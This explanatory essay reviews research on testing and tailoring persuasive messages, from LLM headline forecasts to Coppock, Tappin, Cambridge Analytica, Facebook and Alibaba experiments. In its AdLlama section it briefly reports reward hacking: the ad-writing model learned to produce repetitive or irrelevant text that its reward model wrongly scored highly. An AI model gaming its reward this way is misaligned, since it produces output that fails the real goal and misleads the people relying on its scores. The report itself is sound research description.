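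Headlines provide a harder test. Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy ran 32,487 A/B tests, showing different readers different headlines for the same article. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) gave models 2,892 pairs of these headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which had the higher rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After further training on the results of Upworthy's earlier tests, Qwen3-8B reached 86.5 percent.

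In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.2 percent of readers. The other, which asked why nobody was calling Batman crazy, drew 0.27 percent. Opus and the untrained small model both picked the Batman headline. Jung and An found that the untrained model tends to favour headlines with questions, though these get fewer clicks. They think its answers reflect what people say they like rather than what they click on. Even a trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) beat every larger model that they had asked without training it first.

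Other attempts with untrained models have been less successful. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a series of preregistered attempts to predict A/B tests. The model's accuracy looked respectable only because it guessed the kind of result that was common in the collection, and after adjusting for this its predictions were no better than chance. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a panel of ten simulated readers with a single prompt about a generic reader, and Jung and An report that the panel did worse at ranking headlines. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examined the effect of phrasing a headline as a question, and by Jung and An's account the model's raw answers captured only 39 percent of the real effect. GPT-4 had overestimated effects by a factor of two, so predicted effects can be too large or too small.

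A sender with a large archive of its own tests can therefore predict many results without running new ones. Campaigns cannot, because their archives are smaller and what worked in one election often failed in the next. Swayable's archive had 617 adverts, whereas Jung and An's model learned from some 30,000 headlines on one website. Training on a wider range of experiments may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 studies, which improved the match between predicted and real answers by 36 percent in studies the model had not seen.

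A poor forecaster can still be useful if its forecasts cost almost nothing. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true message effects, choosing the message it ranks highest gains E(M) × 0.3 × τ. With a spread (τ) of 0.5, that is 0.23 points for ten messages, less than half of what a test on 100,000 people gains. But a language model can also write a thousand scripts, and choosing the highest-ranked of those gains 0.49 points, nearly as much as the test. This assumes that the thousand scripts differ as much as ten professional ones would, which is doubtful. It also assumes that the forecaster is equally reliable for extreme cases, but a bias towards questions would do the most damage at the top of a list of a thousand.

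The campaign can guard against that by using the model to cut the thousand scripts to twenty and then testing those on people. On the same assumptions, the twenty would be about 0.36 points better than average before the test. Testing them would still add nearly as much as usual, because the model is weak and leaves 91 percent of the variance between messages unexplained. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also finds simulated respondents unreliable as replacements for people and favours using their answers alongside human data.

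## How much does matching messages to voters add?

A campaign that tests its messages can also use the results to choose which message to show each voter, as long as it recorded respondents' age, party and other traits. Matching helps only if different messages work best for different people.

### Do different voters respond to different messages?

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 adverts on 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential election. In each of 29 weeks, some respondents watched one or two recent campaign adverts, while others watched an advert for car insurance. Both groups then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. The campaign adverts moved ratings by an average of 0.05 scale points in the intended direction, or about 1.2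 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The adverts moved Democrats, Republicans and independents by similar amounts, and their effects were also similar inside and outside the battleground states. Coppock and colleagues therefore advise campaigns to think carefully before spending a lot on tailoring. But similar average responses are mostly relevant to deciding whom to reach, while the value of tailoring depends on how each group responds to different adverts.

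The experiments did find one difference between the parties. Democrats moved by 0.11 scale points after an advert for their own side and by −0.03 after one for the Republicans, while Republicans moved by 0.04 or 0.05 after an advert for either side. The Democrats' pattern is person-by-message variation, but no campaign can use it, because Hillary Clinton's team would not send voters Donald Trump's adverts. To gain from matching, her team needed two adverts of its own that ranked differently with different voters.

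The evidence on matching messages to voters is indirect. Coppock and colleagues split the participants in each experiment into six groups, by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, and estimated how much the true effects varied. For candidate ratings, the standard deviation was 0.15 scale points across these groups, compared with 0.07 across whole experiments, and the variation across groups was too large to be chance. For voting intentions, the standard deviation was 2 percentage points both across groups and across whole experiments, and the groups showed no differences beyond chance.

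These numbers are small in absolute terms, as Coppock and colleagues stress, but their size relative to the average effect is what matters to a campaign choosing between adverts. If an advert typically raises ratings by 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.15 means that some groups could move several times as far and others in the wrong direction. Some of that variation must come from the partisan difference that campaigns can't use, and the rest may include differences in how easily people are moved by adverts in general.

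Jacobs-Harukawa objects that party was the only personal trait on which Coppock and colleagues compared people's responses. They had spent their budget on many short surveys, which left no room to measure personality, moral values or interest in politics. They accept that some mix of message and personal traits may still matter, but warn that publication bias can make responses look more varied than they are. If journals had published only the statistically significant results from their own experiments, readers would have seen four striking results, three negative and one positive. Theorists might then have tried to explain what was special about those adverts or those weeks, even though the results were most likely due to chance.

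Results for climate messages are similar. A team led by Jan Voelkel, now at Cornell University, tested the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change on 13,544 Americans. One member, the geoscientist Jane Willenbring, wanted to learn how to tailor her own messages to particular audiences (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026, *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*). Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans. This contradicts theories that some of these messages should suit particular audiences. But if the groups were equal in size, only about 600 people from each party saw any one message, so the team could easily have missed a two-point difference between the parties.

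Some people can also be easier to persuade than others even when the same messages work on both. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment on 10,527 people with two messages. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. Both worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists. A campaign could use this result to choose whom to write to, but it would have little reason to vary the message, since the longer version did no better than the shorter one.

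*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) comes closer to supporting tailoring. It reanalyses an advertising campaign that had changed Republicans' views about climate change. A model trained on some of the participants predicted which of the others were likely to respond well and which were likely to respond badly. A campaign with such a model should not show its adverts to the second group. Data on a single campaign can't show whether a different advert would have won them over.

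### A targeted advert against the best advert

In the experiment that Druckman described, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared tailored messages with the best generic message. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the experiment ran in two stages in 2022. More than 23,000 people took part in the first stage, which tested video adverts for either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). A control group got only basic information about the policy.

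In the second stage, more than 5,000 new participants got the basic information, a random advert, the best advert overall, or an advert picked for them by a model trained on the first stage. The team also varied the number of traits the model used, from one to four. Matching on a single trait, such as party, was about 70 percent more persuasive than showing everyone the best advert. Adding traits such as age, ideology and moral values did not increase persuasion further.

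This is strong evidence for tailoring, because the comparison is the right one and the second sample was new. But the advantage varied considerably between the two policies, and it was even smaller in another experiment on a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, says targeting is "clearly not mind control" but had a substantial advantage where a campaign wants to convince people on one issue.

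The 70 percent figure is also imprecise. Four equal groups would have had about 1,250 people each. If people's answers typically lay 30 points from the average on a hundred-point scale, chance would shift the measured difference between two groups by about 1.2 points. If the best advert raised support by 4 points and the targeted one by 6.8, an error of that size could produce the measured 70 percent advantage when the true advantage was 40 percent or 100 percent. Splitting the participants between two policies would make each policy's estimate even less certain.

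The gain is also much larger than you would expect from the worked example. In that example, the best of ten messages has a true effect of 1.74 points. To add 70 percent to that, the campaign would need to predict person-by-message differences with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, more than twice the message spread of 0.5. The effects of policy adverts may well vary more from person to person than those of adverts about famous candidates. A video for an immigration bill could stress border security or the hardship of families, and one might well work better on Republicans and the other on Democrats.

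The extra traits may have added nothing because party or ideology captures most of the useful variation, or because the experiment was too small for the model to learn anything from them. Even if each of the 23,000 people had watched one of the 26 adverts that Druckman mentions, each advert would have had only about 900 viewers. Four yes-or-no traits divide those viewers into 16 profiles of about 55 people, and an average based on 55 answers is typically off by about 4 points. With errors that large, the model could hardly have learned which advert suited each profile.

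More data might therefore make more traits useful. But Rand points out that reliable information about voters' attitudes and decisions is much harder to get than information about whether someone bought a product, which Facebook can use to keep improving its targeting. So a campaign in the position of Tappin's team would do best to match its adverts on one well-chosen trait.

### Five attacks on Joe Biden

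Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment also found that tailoring helped, but only among people without a party who had not yet voted. In that group, tailored adverts raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. Across all respondents, tailoring had no significant effect on any outcome. When Jacobs-Harukawa included people without a party who had already voted, the increase in dislike fell to 5.4 points and was no longer significant under other measures of dislike.

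All five adverts attacked Biden, but on different subjects. One warned that he would come for people's guns, and another concerned alleged corruption involving his son Hunter. The others dealt with neglected veterans, Biden's remark about Black Trump supporters, and the idea that Biden and Clinton were mocking the viewer. The model used nine characteristics of each person, including their age, state, ideology and interest in the news.

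Unlike Tappin's team, Jacobs-Harukawa compared the tailored adverts only with random ones. The finding that 98 percent of the gain came from better allocation doesn't show how unaligned voters would have responded if they had all seen the single advert that worked best on that group.

The groups also took part one after the other. Everyone in the first sample got random adverts and everyone in the second got tailored ones, because Jacobs-Harukawa could not afford to divide the second sample at random. The changeover took less than an hour, and several checks found no systematic differences between the groups, so this is less of a concern than the subgroup's small size.

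If the result were exactly right, it would matter a great deal in a close race. Jacobs-Harukawa notes that 35.1 percent of voters in Arizona were registered without a party in 2020, and that Biden won the state by 0.3 points. A shift of 7.1 points among those voters amounts to 2.5 points across the electorate, about eight times the margin. But if the true effect is a quarter as large and half of it fades before people vote, the shift across the electorate falls to roughly 0.3 points. Even that would require Biden's opponent to reach every voter registered without a party, and Biden's campaign could match its adverts to voters too.

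The choice of target may have helped. Jacobs-Harukawa cites Broockman and Kalla, who found that adverts about Trump all had much the same small effect in 2020, while the effects of adverts about Biden varied widely. This may be because voters had already heard most of what anyone could tell them about a sitting president. If so, testing and tailoring help a campaign more when voters are less familiar with the subject.

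### Why a broad message can beat an individual one

Tappin and Jacobs-Harukawa both chose among finished adverts. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used what they call nano-targeting. They broke a message into parts and built a version for each person from the parts a model predicted that person would like.

At the end of March 2025, researchers asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between two climate messages. Each person did this four times. A message could include an emotional opening, a claimed benefit such as jobs or security, and a pledge in any of five areas, including energy, homes and transport. Each pledge was a ban, a tax rise, government intervention or a tax incentive. This gave 28,125 possible messages, too many to test one by one, but the researchers only had to estimate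 how popular each part was.

They then built one broad message from the most popular part in each category. It opened with a positive statement about energy security, offered tax incentives for renewable energy companies and sustainable buildings, and promised investment in new technology for transport and natural resources. In a second experiment, 52 percent of those who got the broad message supported policies to reach net zero emissions, compared with 42 percent of the control group. The broad message clearly outperformed the individual ones, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

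In principle, tailored messages should do no worse on average than broad ones, because a model that properly weighs its data about one person against what works on everybody would use the broad message whenever the personal data was weak. When tailored messages do worse, as they did here, the model has probably given too much weight to its predictions about individuals. It had only four choices per person to learn from. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to their readers over its generic ones, though the tailored messages did only slightly worse on average.

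Part of the ten-point gain may come from the policy described rather than the wording. Someone who hears that net zero means tax incentives rather than bans may support it because that is a more attractive policy. A government that had already settled on bans could not honestly send the same message. The survey also showed which parts people preferred, and these may not be the parts that would change opponents' minds. That could be another reason why the individual messages mostly pleased people who already agreed.

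### The advantage for attack campaigns

Sorace and colleagues also gave some people messages that their model predicted those people would dislike. Tailoring messages this way reduced support for climate protection more than tailoring them to appeal to people increased it.

A campaign against net zero could take advantage of this by telling each voter about the climate policy they are likely to dislike most, perhaps a ban for one person and a tax for another, and every claim could be true. Supporters of a programme have to defend all of it, while opponents can choose which part each voter hears about. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) models targeted messages as a way of getting voters to learn about their own preferences. This fits the case well, since someone vaguely in favour of climate action may discover that it includes a policy they can't accept.

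Tailoring could also help an advert last longer by keeping it away from people who would object to it, even if it makes the advert no more persuasive. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) reports a survey on adverts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, had aimed at particular groups of Americans. People whose ethnicity matched the intended audience were less likely to spot misinformation in the adverts and less likely to report them.

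The British experiment tested a broad message designed to attract people but not one designed to repel them, so it doesn't show whether tailoring helps an attack campaign. An opponent of net zero might do just as well without personal data, by telling everyone about the pledge that was least popular across the whole survey. The broad appeal beat the tailored ones, so a broad attack might also beat tailored attacks.

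Attacks don't have a general advantage either. Coppock and colleagues found that adverts attacking a candidate worked about as well as adverts promoting one. If the asymmetry in Britain is real, it may depend on having a package of policies to attack. Sorace and colleagues suggest that climate campaigners can use the tactic too, by telling each person about the consequence of climate change that he or she would mind most.

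### What the inquiries established about Cambridge Analytica

The inquiries into Cambridge Analytica established how the firm got its personality scores, but they did not show that its adverts changed votes. The regulators were investigating deception and the use of personal data, and measuring persuasion would have required a randomized experiment.

Later accounts differ on what the firm did with the scores. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* describes targeting by psychological profile as the approach the firm turned out to be using, while Tech Policy Press' *Study suggests we should worry about political microtargeting powered by generative AI* notes that later revelations suggested the firm lacked the abilities it claimed. Both could be right, because a firm can have a neuroticism score for every voter in Iowa without knowing which advert to show the neurotic ones.

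In *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, Kreiss (2017) asked why people worried so much about microtargeting when the evidence of harm was generally thin. Kreiss argued that they were anxious about democracy itself and were judging campaigns against an idealised version of it. Experiments since then show that matching adverts to voters' party or policy views can work, but they do little to support the firm's claims about personality.

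Jacobs-Harukawa cites a study of personality matching by Zarouali and colleagues, who used an algorithm to label people as introverts or extraverts and found that political adverts had a stronger effect when they matched the label. Product adverts matched to personality have also drawn more clicks. But an advert that works better than a mismatched one may still work no better than the best generic advert.

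Inferring personality from Facebook likes adds a second source of error. Suppose personality accounts for a tenth of the person-by-message variation, and the firm's scores correlate at 0.4 with people's true personalities. The firm could then use only 0.1 × 0.4², or 1.6 percent, of that variation. In the worked example, this would add about 0.01 points to the gain from testing. Tappin's results suggest that a campaign would do better by matching adverts to voters' party, which needs no Facebook data.

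## What do platforms gain from experiments on millions of users, and what from personal data?

Facebook and Alibaba are far better equipped to test and tailor messages than Cambridge Analytica or any campaign was. They can run an experiment on millions of people in a day, they hold years of records on each person, and they learn within minutes whether someone clicked or bought. If testing and tailoring work anywhere, they should work on platforms like these.

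### Small effects on very many people

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote. It had a link to polling places, a button reading "I Voted", and pictures of up to six of the user's friends who had already clicked the button. Around 600,000 other users got the same message without the pictures, and another 600,000 got no message. Robert Bond and colleagues matched some of these users to public voting records and published the results in *Nature* in 2012. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among people who got no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

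Even with 61 million participants, the standard error was about 0.17 points, because the two comparison groups were small and the team could match only some of their members. Bond and colleagues estimated the total gain at 340,000 votes, including votes by recipients' friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found an increase in turnout (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017), although such reminders usually have less effect in a big election, when many others are already urging people to vote.

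Facebook's voting message had such a small effect that it would be useful only to someone who can reach tens of millions of people. But the part that worked, the faces of friends, came from personal data. Everyone read the same words, while Facebook chose the faces from each user's own list of friends, so strictly speaking the message was tailored. It increased turnout, but the experiment didn't measure whether it changed whom people voted for.

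The emotional contagion study, which Adam Kramer and colleagues published in 2014, covered 689,003 Facebook users and had even smaller effects. For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts are also a crude measure of how people feel. Facebook had not asked the users for permission, and *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) objects that such experiments manipulate what people see on a massive scale, with unknown consequences for them.

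### What an ordinary A/B test gains

Companies run most of their A/B tests on more mundane changes, such as page layouts, and most of these changes achieve very little. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues analysed about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Most effects were close to zero, while the best 2 percent of ideas produced about three quarters of the total gain. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, often describes a change to how Bing displayed advert headlines. The idea was treated as a low priority for months, but it raised revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

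A bell curve would almost never produce such an outlier. Azevedo and colleagues show that when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, a company does better to try many of them in smaller tests than to measure a few precisely. A campaign with ten competent adverts for one candidate probably wouldn't gain as much from this, because none of the ten is likely to be far more effective than the others.

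On a platform that engineers have already improved for years, even a valuable gain can be small. PPC Land's *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test* reports that a new way of ordering products raised the value of sales by about a third of one percent. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) notes that effects in online experiments are often extremely small compared with the differences between individual users. Even a large test may therefore fail to distinguish a valuable change from zero. If customers' spending has a standard deviation of three times the average, a company needs about 11 million customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.36 percent. Hardly any political campaign could run a test that large. For a platform, two hundred such gains would double sales if they all held up and compounded.

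### A model trained on old adverts

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has used the results of past adverts to train a language model that writes new ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which is part of a tool for advertisers. A bookshop owner might type in a line about spending the weekend with a new book, and the model suggests other wordings. The owner can pick or edit the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often.

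The team first needed a reward model to predict which texts people would click on. Many advertisers had already written several texts for the same advert while keeping the picture, title and target audience unchanged. From these, the team formed about 7 million pairs, using only texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as the winner. The reward model gives each text a score, *r*, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that the first text wins:

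P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts that won get high probabilities.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time. That is better than it sounds, because the winner depends partly on chance, which no model can predict. If a text has a true click-through rate of 3 percent and gets 2,000 views, its measured rate will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points.

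Next, the team had the language model write texts, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores. They deducted points for length and for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing. After enough steps, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, because the language model was learning to produce texts that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. The team therefore chose an earlier version of the language model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

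From February to April 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen American advertisers, while another 17,632 got a model that had only learned to imitate good adverts. The click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, or about 3.3 percent instead of 3.1. This estimate adjusts for the advertisers' earlier results and other characteristics. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to about twice the estimate.

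Part of AdLlama's gain in click-through rate may not come from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 ad versions each, compared with 16.8 in the other group. This gave Facebook's delivery system more versions to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average text was no better. The other group also used a language model, so the experiment did not compare AdLlama with human writers. Jiang and colleagues, who all work or have worked for Meta, trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

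AdLlama uses no information about the person who will read the advert. It extends message testing by applying the lessons of millions of comparisons to texts that nobody has tested. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for political conversations follows the same principle. AdLlama was built on a small model from 2023, but the success of Jung and An's headline predictor suggests that training on real responses still helps in 2026.

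### When an A/B test compares different people

On Facebook, the two adverts in an A/B test often go to different kinds of people. Whenever a user could see an advert, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The winner depends on how much each has bid and on a prediction of how the user will respond to each advert. An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two adverts, but the user sees that advert only if it wins an auction.

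Suppose younger people click on 4 percent of adverts and older people on 2 percent, and two adverts work equally well on both groups. The algorithm predicts that younger people will prefer advert A, so 80 percent of the people who see it are young, while 80 percent of those who see advert B are old. Advert A then gets a click-through rate of 3.6 percent and advert B gets 2.4 percent. An advertiser would wrongly conclude that A is 50 percent better, because the test mixes the effect of the message with the effect of who saw it.

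Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common this is by comparing audiences on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarize a user's behaviour. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22 percent of the differences between audiences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Meta also offers "lift" tests, which compare an advert with no advert. The platform runs the auction the same way for everyone and removes the advert at the last moment for the control group, so both groups contain the kind of people the algorithm picks. In 3,204 lift tests, only 0.16 percent of the differences were that large.

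Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, say that the company intends A/B tests to work this way. A shop that will keep advertising on Facebook wants to know which advert does better when Facebook's algorithm delivers it. This defence is reasonable for the shop, but a campaign that wants to use the winning argument on television or in leaflets could easily choose the wrong argument. *The A-B Test Deception* makes the same objection on behalf of researchers who want to know how people respond to an advert's content.

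Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both adverts the same goal, audience, budget and bids, and by fixing where on the platform they appear. Only three tests in the sample met all these conditions. Burtch and colleagues found 17 more over two years and set up another. They saw no imbalance in any of them, but the number of tests is small.

Researchers who use adverts to study opinions have had the same problem. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports signs that Meta's system did not distribute the study's adverts at random, and the team had too little information about individual viewers to correct for it. The problem may also have affected AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the text because everything else about the advert was the same. But the advertisers fixed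 only the target audience, and Facebook may have shown the two texts to different people within it. If so, the reward model partly learned which texts attract frequent clickers.

### Taking personal data away

On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, Alibaba randomly split 555,800 customers who opened its shopping app into two groups. One group saw the usual homepage, which recommends products based on the customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other group, the algorithm could use only data on products and sellers, so it recommended popular products. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the click-through rate was 1.1 percent in the second group, compared with 4.5 percent in the first, and that sales from the recommendations were 81 percent lower.

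Without personal data, the homepage showed nearly everyone the same small set of products. The number of different products on it fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where one of the researchers now works. A thousand products took up about 90 percent of the space. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 percent of their homepage sales, and leading sellers lost 79 percent. The main paper on the experiment, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, also found larger losses for niche sellers.

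The 81 percent loss applies only to the homepage recommendations, though it is far larger than any effect found in research on political persuasion. Customers who didn't find what they wanted there searched for it instead, and the search bar still worked normally. The extra sales through search offset 52.8 percent of the loss. Yuan and colleagues put the increase in search purchases at 6.4 percent, which implies that customers normally spent almost seven times as much through search as through the recommendations. On those figures, total sales across the two routes fell by about 5 percent.

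Alibaba also had no time to adapt during the experiment. Its engineers had spent years refining the personalized homepage, and they would presumably design a better generic one if it were permanent. Yuan and colleagues cite a review by Jannach and Jugovac in which new algorithms usually beat lists of popular items by single-digit percentages, so the loss at Alibaba may be unusually large. Comparing the 81 percent with the 0.36 percent that Alibaba gained from a new ranking model is also misleading, because the first figure is for removing personal data altogether and the second is for a single improvement.

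In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) removed only some of the data, but for more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Normally an online shop tells Meta who has bought something on its website, and the algorithm learns to show the shop's adverts to people likely to buy. If you buy a pair of shoes and the algorithm classes us as similar, I will see an advert for those shoes, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* explains. For a small share of users, the team had the algorithm use Meta's own records to look for people likely to click on the advert instead.

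In both conditions, a random control group didn't see the advert, so the team could count only the customers who bought because of it. The median cost of gaining such a customer was $38.16 with the off-site data. At the median loss in effectiveness, it would rise to $49.93 without the data, 31 percent more, and small advertisers would suffer most. The team also checked who was still buying six months later. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), their earlier presentation, reports that each of these long-term customers cost 16 percent more without the data.

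This experiment changed who saw each advert but not the advert itself. The 31 percent therefore measures the value of better audience selection and provides little evidence about tailoring. It also doesn't measure the value of all personal data, because Meta could still use everything it knew from its own apps. Alibaba, by contrast, used personal data to tailor which products each customer saw, though not the case for buying them.

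Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, tested the effect of using personal data to tailor adverts, without the platform's cooperation. They had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced the adverts Facebook had chosen for them with adverts Facebook had chosen for other people. Clicks on adverts fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Over 19 weeks, these users also spent 13 percent less time on Facebook, although the amount they would have wanted in return for giving it up for a month didn't change. People apparently prefer adverts Facebook has picked for them to adverts it has picked for someone else. The experiment didn't include adverts picked to suit everyone.

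### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence that personal data can improve the wording of an advert. The researchers couldn't select Facebook users by personality, so they selected them by what they had liked. People who like "Stargate", for instance, tend to be introverted, and people who like "Making People Laugh" tend to be extraverted. In the first of three experiments, the team advertised a British beauty retailer to introverted and extraverted women, with some adverts written for each group. In the second, they advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a trait that involves preferring novelty over convention.

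The first campaign reached 3.1 million people, 390 of whom bought something. Women who saw an advert written for their own personality type were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw one written for the opposite type, though no more likely to click. In the second campaign, people were 1.31 times as likely to install the app if the advert matched. Both ratios compare matched adverts with mismatched ones, but we can work out how a generic advert would have done from the results for each group.

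| Product and outcome | Audience | Advert written for this audience | Advert written for the opposite type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases per 100,000 people | Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| | Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, installs per 100,000 people | High openness | 478 | 537 |
| | Low openness | 956 | 415 |

If the retailer had shown the introverted adverts to everyone, an audience split equally between introverts and extraverts would have made 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people. Matching adverts to personality would have brought in 15.1, so matching adds 11 percent rather than 54. This gain depends on the difference between 117 purchases by extraverts who saw extraverted adverts and 90 by those who saw introverted ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

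For the crossword app, matching did slightly worse than a single advert would have. The advert for people low in openness got more installs from both groups, so showing it to everyone would have brought in 746 installs per 100,000 people, compared with 717 from matching. Personality affected how people responded, but not which advert worked best for them. Picking the better advert after seeing the results slightly exaggerates how well it would do, but the same is true of the matched adverts in the first campaign.

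The third experiment advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. An advert about winding down after a hard day got 1.15 times as many installs as the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" advert. Everyone was in the same audience, so this was essentially a message test, with the idea for the message drawn from personality research. Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that the new text was not simply more appealing to everyone, but a company selling games to this audience could choose the better advert without knowing that.

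Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned people to the adverts at random. Its delivery algorithm chose who saw each advert, so the people who saw matching adverts may have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatched ones. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies, but thought them highly unlikely to explain these results.

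Their defence is stronger for the beauty campaign. An algorithm that generally found better customers for one set of adverts would make those adverts look better in both audiences. To make each set look better with its own audience, it would also have to favour the matching adverts. Each combination of advert and audience also reached a similar number of people, between 762,000 and 814,000. In the crossword campaign the range was 8,926 to 29,277, which suggests that the algorithm treated the adverts very differently. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, and in the crossword campaign for gender too, but Burtch and colleagues, including Gordon, later found imbalances in many characteristics that outsiders can't see.

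### Finding buyers and changing minds

A shop can offer each person a different product. Alibaba had two billion listings, and a pair of children's shoes that suits one customer is useless to most others. Tailoring beats testing when, as here, people differ far more in what they want than products differ in average appeal. A political campaign can describe its candidate differently to different voters, but it can't offer them a different candidate.

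Tastes also tend to last. Someone who bought running shoes last year may well buy another pair, and a parent of a baby needs nappies every week. A shop sees the same customer accept or ignore hundreds of offers, so it has something like the repeated trials that doctors need to find out which drug suits a patient. Each click or purchase improves the next recommendation, while a political campaign has no such record of each person's votes.

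But predicting what people will buy isn't the same as influencing them. Suppose a shop shows an advert for running shoes to 1,000 people who have been comparing running shoes all week, and 50 buy a pair. Another 1,000 people, chosen at random, see the same advert, and 5 buy a pair. If 47 of the 50 buyers and 3 of the 5 would have bought the shoes anyway, the advert caused three sales in the first group and two in the second, even though the first group bought ten times as many pairs. UBC Sauder also warns about researchers who credit an advert with a purchase that someone had already decided on.

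Wernerfelt and colleagues avoided this mistake by using control groups, so the adverts did attract the extra customers in their results. But the adverts may only have told people about products they would have liked anyway, which helps both buyers and sellers without changing anyone's tastes.

The Alibaba experiment offers evidence of both processes. When the homepage stopped using personal data, it showed customers 91 percent fewer clothes, and they looked at 9 percent more clothes through search. In categories that matched their earlier interests, they typed longer and more specific queries, as people do when they already know what they want. The homepage also showed over four times as many groceries and household goods as before, and customers looked at 26 percent more of these through search too. Yuan and colleagues call the first process demand fulfilment and the second demand formation.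 If they are right, showing everyone the same popular products was enough to give some customers new wants, even without personal data.

Opinions are harder to shift than clicks, even when a platform changes a lot of what people see. At Alibaba, a different homepage cut clicks by three quarters within a day. Around the 2020 presidential election, researchers working with Meta reduced the content from politically like-minded sources in some Facebook users' feeds by about a third for three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered measures of political attitudes. The change was not meant to persuade anyone, and a feed designed to persuade might do more.

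Campaigns can expect results closer to a shop's when they look for people who already agree with them. A supporter who might donate is like a customer who might buy, and the campaign sees straight away whether they donate. Trump's 2016 team spent most of its Facebook budget asking people to act, the purpose for which Facebook's data are most useful.

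## Are language models more persuasive when they know about the person?

Tappin's team could match adverts to people because it had the responses of thousands of earlier viewers. A language model asked to write a message for a 50-year-old Republican nurse usually has no such data, so the gain from tailoring depends on how well it predicts what will appeal to her.

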